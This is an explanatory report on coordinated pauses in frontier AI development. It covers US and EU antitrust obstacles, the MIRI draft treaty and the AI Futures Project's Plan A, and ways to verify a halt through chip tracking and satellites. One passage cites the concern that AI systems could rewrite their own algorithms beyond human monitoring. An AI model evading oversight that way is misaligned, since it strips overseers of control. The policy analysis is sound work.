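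The agreement does not have to be written or signed, and courts can infer one from what companies told each other and then did. In a criminal case, the agreement itself is the offense, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone carried it out, according to Justice Department guidance cited in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Companies that signed a pause could therefore have broken the law even if they never began it.

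A company that offers to stop if its rivals do takes a greater antitrust risk than one that decides to stop alone. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Valassis had told investors on a call how it would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival cooperated. The FTC relied on a separate law against unfair competition, which didn't require it to show that the rival had accepted. Anthropic has made a similar conditional statement, that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did, but for a very different purpose.

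OpenAI makes another kind of conditional promise in its charter, which is to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance, which might turn the promise into an agreement to limit output.

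On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging antitrust violations. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies formed an agreement largely in public, when the leaders of the other three companies endorsed the essay, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable.

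*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July letter from AI company employees. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Their lead lawyer says that AI could "kill us all" if the companies' private deals control its safety.

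The plaintiffs have a weak case on the public record so far. The executives named no common limit or date, and Anthropic acted alone when it later delayed its training. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent ruling against consumers who said Google's deals had held back innovation in search. They lost because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers may find it just as hard to prove that they would have had a better model.

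Even a weak case takes time and money to defend. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the lawsuit. A signed and monitored pause would remove the plaintiffs' biggest difficulty, which is proving that an agreement exists.

### Illegal in itself, or weighed for its effects

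Once a court has found an agreement, it usually applies one of two tests. It judges most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But it treats a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as illegal *per se* (in themselves). Companies cannot defend such an agreement by showing that it did more good than harm.

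A joint pause resembles a restriction of output because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing products. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that the court's choice of legal test would decide the case, and that this choice depends partly on the form of the agreement. A promise to slow the development of capabilities together looks much worse to a court than a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

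Courts sometimes avoid the *per se* test when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when competitors need common rules for their product to exist. The teams in a football league, for example, have to agree on the size of the field. AI companies could argue that nobody can build a safe frontier model without some shared restraint, but that argument would be awkward for companies that already sell frontier models to the public and describe them as safe.

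A safety motive might not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose ethics code banned competitive bidding. The engineers said that price competition would produce dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. In 1990 it ruled against Washington lawyers who represented poor defendants and had jointly refused new cases until the city paid them more, although better pay might have improved their clients' defense.

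Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. The second reason only partly distinguishes AI from the engineers' case, because a collapsing bridge can also kill people who had no part in the contract. The size of the risk is the better argument, but a judge would have to accept a disputed forecast to rely on it.

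A company's lawyers also have to consider the consequences of misjudging whether a pause is legal. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. These risks might well lead a general counsel to advise against a pause that would probably survive in court.

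### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for frontier developers to stop when tests reveal a danger. Suppose tests show that one company's model can break into well-defended computer networks. The company stops training that model and stops developing or releasing similar ones. It or an auditor notifies the other developers, who also stop work on similar models. None of them publishes related research. They resume only after someone has investigated the capability, put precautions in place and confirmed that the models meet set safety thresholds.

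Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ mainly in who obliges the companies to stop. Felstead estimated the antitrust risk of each.

| | What makes a company stop | Felstead's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Its own decision, under public pressure | Little, as there is no agreement |
| **Pausing agreement** | A contract among the developers | Considerable, and possibly illegal *per se* |
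| **Mutual auditor** | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| **Pausing requirements** | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

With a mutual auditor, the developers sign no agreement with one another. But each promises to pause when the auditor reports that a rival's model has failed a test, so one company's result still reduces another's output. Felstead thinks the companies would have a better argument for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and used objective tests that left it no discretion.

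Recent cases about hotel prices suggest that an AI auditor would also be safer telling developers only to pause, without passing on a rival's test results. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had allegedly coordinated room rates through the same software supplier. In 2025 another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' confidential information. METR keeps each company's information separate, which probably helps protect the companies legally.

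A pause works only if it has commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating. Felstead observes that these same features would prove an agreement's existence and terms. A company that pauses voluntarily avoids the legal risk by leaving them out, but it has no assurance that its rivals will stop too.

### The waiver dispute

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI disagreed that safety work had to wait for a waiver. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and cited aviation as an industry in which competitors help each other with safety.

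The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said this was his personal opinion. At an event in Washington he said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that rules would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, while an exemption would let established ones stop competing with each other. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere also objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

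Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. On 17 September he said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He was considering updating the government's 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that within three weeks AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. By then they were asking for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, much more than Amodei's waiver for conversations.

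Two enforcers from the Biden administration thought the companies needed no exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who had led the antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. By November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) had asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

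They were partly talking about different things. Under existing law, companies can probably share warnings about attacks, report accidents to one another and test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their public models in 2025. Felstead also expects most such cooperation to be lawful under the rule of reason. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq treats discussions of release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation as much closer to being unlawful. Kanter is therefore probably right about safety cooperation in general, but a binding joint pause could still be unlawful.

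Ferguson's suspicion fits some pauses better than others. A pause on all training would protect the leaders, who could go on selling the best models while challengers were unable to improve theirs. If the pause stopped only training beyond the current frontier, challengers could use the time to catch up. An exemption that required the second kind of pause and expired after a fixed period would answer much of the objection.

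### The legal routes

| | Who has to act | Whether it would cover a joint pause | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Business review letter** | Justice Department | Only if the department accepts the plan | Does not stop them |
| **National Cooperative Research and Production Act** | Companies, by notifying the government | Probably not without an amendment | Limits damages for work it covers |
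| **New agency guidelines** | Justice Department and FTC | If they say so | May persuade a judge |
| **New exemption in law** | Congress | If the text includes pauses | Blocks claims it covers |
| **Government rule requiring a pause** | Congress, or a regulator it has authorized | Yes | Removes most of the basis for them |

Under existing law, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter saying whether it would sue. The department can reply that it has no present intention of suing, reply that it would sue, or decline to answer. Even after a favorable letter, it can change its mind. Felstead suggests that AI companies may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off. He thinks the department could help by inviting requests.

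The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and expanded in 1993, protects joint research. Courts must apply the rule of reason to the projects it covers. If companies notify the government of a project, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than three times that amount. Joint safety testing would probably qualify. But the law excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets or provides its products, and most restrictions on a participant's other research. A pause could involve both kinds of restriction.

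In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead proposes amending the law to allow limits on output that are clearly tied to reducing risk. Companies would have to adopt these limits through an open process, for a limited time and subject to review. They could pause after discovering a dangerous new capability, for example, but not merely to escape the pressure of competition. A court would still weigh the pause under the rule of reason, and the engineers' case shows how it might rule.

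A safe harbor, meaning a promise not to treat defined conduct as illegal, could come from the agencies or from Congress. Until December 2024, the agencies' guidelines had "safety zones" for collaborations between companies that together held no more than 20 percent of a market, and for joint research that had at least three independent rivals. Such limits suit ordinary joint ventures, but a pause that covered only a fifth of the market would do little to slow the race. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against withdrawing the guidelines. The agencies began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Any replacement can guide the agencies' own decisions but cannot create an exemption that binds private plaintiffs.

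Congress could do that, and has a model in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies that exchange information about cyberthreats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models, which Felstead thinks has considerable merit. The exemption would protect a company that warned another about a dangerous capability, but its wording does not clearly protect an agreement between the two to stop work afterwards.

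Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defense, with the president's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It might suit an administration that prefers voluntary pledges to regulation, but Trump would first have to decide that slowing AI development served national defense.

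The White House accord may not protect the companies from competition law. In 1940, oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known of and encouraged their scheme. The Court said that such informal approval gave them no immunity.

A government rule would be the simplest solution legally, because companies that stop when the law requires it are not conspiring with each other. Amodei's proposed waiting period would work this way, so companies would not need a waiver to observe it. The same would be true of a pause agreed between governments, if each imposed it on its own companies by law. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest route but the least likely in the near term. In the meantime, companies can lawfully ask for legislation together, and even the subscribers suing them do not object to that.

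### The European position

An American exemption would not protect companies from the European Commission, which can fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. The EU treaty lists limits on "technical development" among prohibited agreements, and the AdBlue case shows that the Commission will act against such limits alone. The Commission also does not need to find a formal agreement. A senior official said in March 2026, when discussing pricing software, that coordinated behavior or an exchange of information could be enough.

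European law allows agreements that promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. A pause among all the leading developers might not leave enough competition. The Commission's 2023 guidelines are more lenient toward agreements meant solely to ensure that companies follow precise requirements in a binding international treaty. The guidelines were written for sustainability goals such as reducing pollution, and it is unclear whether AI safety would count as one.

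## Two draft agreements for a US–China halt on frontier AI

A pause agreed between governments would avoid most of the antitrust problem. The two most detailed proposals for one come from American nonprofits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty article by article. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers human extinction a plausible result of building superintelligence with today's methods. The AI Futures Project published the other proposal, Plan A, in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story that the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction".

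Both agreements would begin with the United States and China, put nearly all AI chips under monitoring, and let people keep using existing models. The biggest difference is that MIRI's draft would immediately stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades, while Plan A would let it improve at an agreed pace until about 2035 and then pause further progress.

### Training limits in the MIRI draft

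MIRI would limit the computation used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on a chip.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No approval or monitoring |
| **10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | Advance report, approved techniques only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
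| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Banned |
| **Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP** | Banned |

The upper limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model in 2025, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low to leave a margin for error. They point out that the Washington naval treaty also set limits below what its parties already had. Further training has a separate limit because many developers have already released their models for anyone to download. A treaty can't stop people from running those models, but it might stop them from making the models much stronger.

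The draft also limits unmonitored chips, because its other rules would fail if a developer could do a large training run in secret. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in training. At that speed, a run of 10²² operations takes about a week, but a run of 10²⁴ takes two years, during which someone might detect it. Hobbyists would rarely own enough chips to break the rule by accident.

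A technical body under a council of the two governments could authorize larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing. In an emergency, its director could tighten or loosen the limits for 30 days, after which the change would lapse unless both governments agreed to it.

### Limits on research

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year as researchers find better methods. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need anyone's approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation by a factor of about seven.

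MIRI's draft would therefore restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which projects could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. Governments would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modeling or medical diagnosis, could continue as long as it didn't advance general AI.

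The drafters say they dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists sometimes accept prohibitions voluntarily. Asilomar is a weak precedent, because the biologists' pause was short and required little sacrifice, whereas MIRI would ask thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of well-paid people to leave their field for an unknown number of years.

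### Chips and existing models under the MIRI draft

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger chip clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. Big data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. A company with a small cluster might have to move its chips into a larger center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Companies could keep selling access to existing models run inside these facilities. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

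Chip factories could also keep working under monitoring, although the two governments could cap annual output to stop either from stockpiling chips. Normally, only members could buy AI chips from other members. The rule for chipmaking machines is stricter, and both the United States and China would have to approve each transfer. Scher and colleagues explain that chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a country that left the agreement after acquiring a whole chip industry could keep making chips long afterwards.

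For China this is a mixed offer. It could buy foreign chips that American export controls now block. But the technical body would have to approve every transfer, and each government could veto that body's decisions, so Washington could still block a shipment. Any one member could block a sale in Iran's purchasing channel in much the same way. The ban on research into chip manufacturing would also seem to stop Chinese factories from catching up with Taiwan's in making the best chips.

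The permission to keep running existing models is also outdated. In August 2025 the drafters judged that models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so controlling training would be enough. They warned that once AI could automate much of its own development, an agreement would also have to control how models were used, which would require more intrusive monitoring. By Amodei's account this automation has begun, so a government that adopted the draft now would need the rules on model use that the drafters had hoped to avoid.

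### A gradual start and its costs

MIRI does not expect governments to sign all this at once. It proposes to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add restrictions as political support grows. The chip rules could also take effect in stages. In one version, countries would declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent, in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. This would match the workload to the number of inspectors, but would also give a government more time to hide its smaller clusters.

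The drafters concede several drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments would gain powers, some of which could help an authoritarian regime. The United States would also give up its technological lead, which the drafters estimate at about six months over the nearest Chinese company. The shortness of that lead is the main reason American officials worry about slowing down, though it might also make the lead seem a small loss.

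### Plan A's deal, pause and restart

In the AI Futures Project's story, a series of alarming advances convinces an American president that the United States can't control AI while racing China. The two governments make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the deal as an arms control agreement that would free each country from worrying that the other was cutting corners.

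The fullest public summary of Plan A is *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan but is not a listed author. Under the plan, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. The two countries would then locate nearly all existing chips and move them into data centers that both could audit. Each government would still regulate its own companies.

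Companies could still train and sell new models, but only up to a ceiling on capabilities. From the early 2030s both countries would raise the ceiling at the same rate until 2035, when AI would have reached the level of the best human experts. Alexander gives two reasons for stopping there. Such models would be similar enough to current ones that today's alignment methods might still mostly work, and if those methods failed, guards and other AI systems could probably still contain the models inside secure data centers. Huge numbers of these models would then work on alignment, and development would resume in 2040 if that work had succeeded.

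In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described four principles behind the plan: buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely and keep the progress reversible. If a deal halted training but not chip production and collapsed after five years, the two countries would resume the race with far more computing power than they had when they stopped. To reverse that buildup, Kokotajlo would have them destroy the data centers built since the deal.

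The second principle contradicts MIRI's rules, which would make it illegal to share much of what Plan A would require companies to publish about how they train their models. Kokotajlo argues that openness improves safety research and lets outsiders spot dangerous practices. A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan replied that the field has always advanced through open publication, and that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter rules if governments would support them. Publication does little harm if dangerous AI will always need enormous data centers, but otherwise Plan A would give the methods for building it to countries and groups that never joined.

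Its timing is also a problem. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which implies even odds that this happens before his deal is signed. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That would save time, and he expects it to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American advances. He and his colleagues put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent.

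### What each country could still make, buy and use

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's chip rules with how governments have long regulated foods such as eggs or milk. The table lists Plan A's rules alongside MIRI's.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **Making AI chips** | Monitored factories, possibly with a cap on output | Registered, inspected factories that supply only licensed customers |
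| **Buying AI chips** | Members, with approval for each transfer | Registered buyers, who need permission to resell |
| **Using existing models** | Allowed in monitored data centers | Allowed in monitored data centers |
| **Getting better models** | Only small or specially authorized ones | Yes, up to the shared ceiling |
| **Countries that stay out** | No chips or chipmaking machines, but they can rent computing power | Invited to join as observers, with data centers, AI access and a share of the wealth |

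MIRI's draft would mainly let members keep the AI they already have, while Plan A would give them a growing supply of better AI. A government would therefore have more to lose by cheating on Plan A or leaving it. But the parties would keep moving toward the capabilities they fear, and would have to agree repeatedly on how far to go.

### How each halt would end

North Korea's and Iran's agreements ran into trouble partly over what would happen when they ended, and few writers on AI pauses have considered what would happen when a pause ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the treaties included a test for deciding when it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit terms mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

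Finke graded the possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement by four standards. These are the ones that bear most on the two drafts.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A fixed date** | Low | High | Medium | High |
| **Enough progress on safety** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **A single global AI project** | Medium | High | Low | Low |
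| **Withdrawal after extraordinary events** | Low | Low | High | Medium |

The MIRI draft relies on the second and third. It suggests continuing the halt until alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, until there are strong controls on misuse, and until there is a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Plan A has a target date, but Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment by 2040.

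Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out what safe development requires. If the parties could not agree on the conditions for safe development, they could extend the limits for another two years or let the agreement end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave on four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took that long, so the parties would have time to stay ahead if an outsider started building one.

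The important difference is that if the governments disagree, the limits expire under Finke's plan but stay in place under MIRI's. A government that wanted to race could refuse to extend Finke's limits and wait for them to expire. Its companies would see this coming and prepare, as shipyards and weapons laboratories did before earlier deadlines. MIRI's rules require both governments to consent before the limits are raised. That protects against a hasty restart, but a country that had fallen behind could withhold consent to hold back its rival long after the danger had passed. Governments would probably find Finke's version easier to sign, and MIRI's would be more likely to last until the safety work was done.

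### Amodei's four levels of agreement

For the last step of his plan, Amodei distinguishes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-made biological weapons up to a full pause. Before Trump and Xi met in September, he hoped they could agree on the bioweapons ban. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026) quotes him calling a speed limit on AI progress the "more long-term thing", which he expected to be "very difficult" because of AI's military value.

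The MIRI draft belongs at the top of this scale. Plan A starts by limiting the speed of AI development and becomes a full pause in 2035, so the less ambitious agreement is in effect preparation for the more ambitious one.

The bioweapons ban would be much easier to agree on because neither government would give up anything it openly wants. Both have already promised under the Biological Weapons Convention not to make such weapons by any means. A new agreement would add to that promise if it required companies to keep their models from helping terrorists, which is in both countries' interest because an epidemic could spread to either. It wouldn't slow the race, but it would give the two governments some practice dealing with each other on AI.

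### Where Washington and Beijing stand

After the September summit, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged officials to raise pacing there. The think tank IFP wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them.

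Trump and Xi discussed AI again at their November meeting in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included that promise. Nothing announced so far would limit anyone's training runs, chips or research.

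Both governments have been hostile to pacing. Trump called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In China, the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's September essay as a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said such fearmongering disrupted global cooperation on AI.

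The Chinese complaint has some basis. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay's proposals to Washington included keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and cracking down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. China would therefore be asked to slow down and stay behind, with no supply rights in return. Japan also accepted an inferior position in 1922, but it got a halt to American fortifications in the western Pacific in exchange.

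Some Chinese commentary has been less dismissive. Analysts at Fudan University read Anthropic's June statement as a proposal for a collective pause that could work only if both countries took part.

Plan A offers China much more than Amodei does, including access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to reach the frontier. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Washington would reject it for this reason. Beijing, however, would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment. In Friedman's view, no amount of verification helps if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

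Another critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether China expects to lose, given its strength in electricity, robots and many kinds of manufacturing. A Plan A author replied that if China did catch up, it would want a deal less but the United States would want one more. That is true, but each government may believe it is winning or soon will be, in which case neither has much reason to compromise.

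### Whether China would evade the terms

A Plebe's Site, a blog that opposes such agreements, calls relying on China's word "national suicide" because AI development happens in secret and can't be detected the way a nuclear test can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* also raises the concern that AI systems may rewrite their own algorithms until people can no longer understand or monitor them.

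Both drafts are designed to work without trust between the two countries. MIRI assumes that each will suspect the other of hiding chips. It therefore proposes that both countries track the chips, which are expensive, specialized and needed by the thousand, and that each be allowed to use its own intelligence services as well as the joint inspectors. MIRI acknowledges that this could fail and that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the agreement.

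The AI Futures Project assumes that China will cheat as much as it can. It estimates that China could hide about 1.5 percent of its chips and would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. The plan depends heavily on that estimate, but in *Additional research for Plan A* the team acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says its members had different intuitions about them.

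### The benefits a halt would forgo

MIRI accepts that its halt would delay valuable technology but argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the delay. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but MIRI wants a halt long enough to be sure, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and governments can shorten a long halt more easily than they can renew a short one that has expired.

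Alexander thinks the delay should last decades at most, because while people wait for advanced AI they remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that it might help prevent. Under Plan A, people would hardly notice a slowdown. The economy would grow by about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033, and the parties would cap further growth at one doubling a year. Only 8 percent of Americans would still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and everyone would receive a generous dividend.

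No large economy has ever grown at close to that speed, so these numbers are a poor basis for deciding what a pause would cost. Kokotajlo's more modest argument is easier to believe. He expects that even if AI stopped improving today, people would spend 20 years finding uses for it, with effects comparable to the internet's. This also helps MIRI's case, since the halt it proposes would leave existing models in use.

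### Who would hold the power

Plan A's critics worry most about surveillance. If the economy comes to run on AI and nearly all AI runs in monitored data centers, governments could watch almost everything people do with it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan would cap computing power for fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, about a millionth of the up to 100 billion allowed for uses without that privacy. The plan would also ban the release of more advanced models for people to run on their own computers.

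One author replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without that ban and with much more private use. He conceded that the two governments could adopt the monitoring and drop the privacy protections, but said they could do the same under any of the alternatives. He argued that Plan A at least leaves advanced AI in the hands of more companies and countries, and lets the public see how they train it.

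The same critic objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI to learn on the job. Chinese regulators consider it acceptable, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until Xi gives in. The author replied that bargaining case by case would still be better than an uncontrolled race, and invited better ideas. MIRI's procedure is that nothing changes unless both governments agree. Other countries could join discussions but would have no vote unless the two governments admitted them to the council.

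Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that this invites authoritarianism by arguing that the current race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They would limit the new authorities' powers and have several countries share those powers. Their comparison is persuasive to readers who expect superintelligence within a few years, but readers who think it is decades away would be accepting inspectors, chip registers and banned research now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

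## How a halt in AI development could be checked

Under either the MIRI draft or Plan A, each government would need its own evidence that the other had stopped. Most proposed methods check compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats compute as one of the most promising things to verify because frontier AI depends on it. An inspector would first find the chips, then try to learn what they were being used for, and finally look for research that needs very few of them.

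### Finding and counting the chips

Sales records are the easiest place to start. Nvidia already has records of who bought its chips, and the factories have records of how many they shipped. Most AI chips are in data centers too big to hide, and Plan A would use customer records to trace the rest. Together, these methods are expected to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Handing over the records would reveal who bought which chips, but not how anyone builds a model.

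Records become less useful once a buyer resells a chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Outside estimates of China's total compute also vary widely, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out, so an inspector starting today would not know what total to expect.

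Chip smuggling may make a halt look harder to verify than it would be under an agreement. Some smuggled chips probably run in ordinary commercial data centers. China has no duty to enforce American export controls, but it would have to declare those data centers under a treaty it had signed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centers. Such sites may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many locations. The supply chain is narrow, however. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and again at the data center, then install cameras to check that they stayed there. This could begin at once, but it requires a government to let foreigners into its most valuable industrial sites.

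A chip could also report its own location by exchanging messages with servers in known places. The response time would show the chip's maximum distance from each server, because no signal travels faster than light. For example, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometers away. The method can reveal only a general location, so it exposes little sensitive information. However, each chip would identify itself with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's position. Scher and Thiergart think the method probably requires more secure chips than those now in use.

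American authorities already use a cruder version: they have secretly put tracking devices in selected chip shipments that they suspected were going to China, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. These devices can expose a smuggler, but they can't produce a national count of chips.

Some ways of checking a halt need no permission from the country under suspicion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require, and satellite images and energy monitoring require the least. An H100 AI chip draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would draw up to about 350 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can show the construction, the cooling equipment and the power lines. The satellites are already overhead, so the inspected country gives up no further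 secrets.

A satellite image does not show which chips are inside a building, and smaller sites barely stand out. Five thousand H100s need only about 3.5 megawatts, about as much as many factories use. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect a government that broke a training ban to prefer many modest sites. Satellites and power readings can help rule out a giant secret data center, but not one project spread across many small sites.

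### A hidden project with one chip in 400

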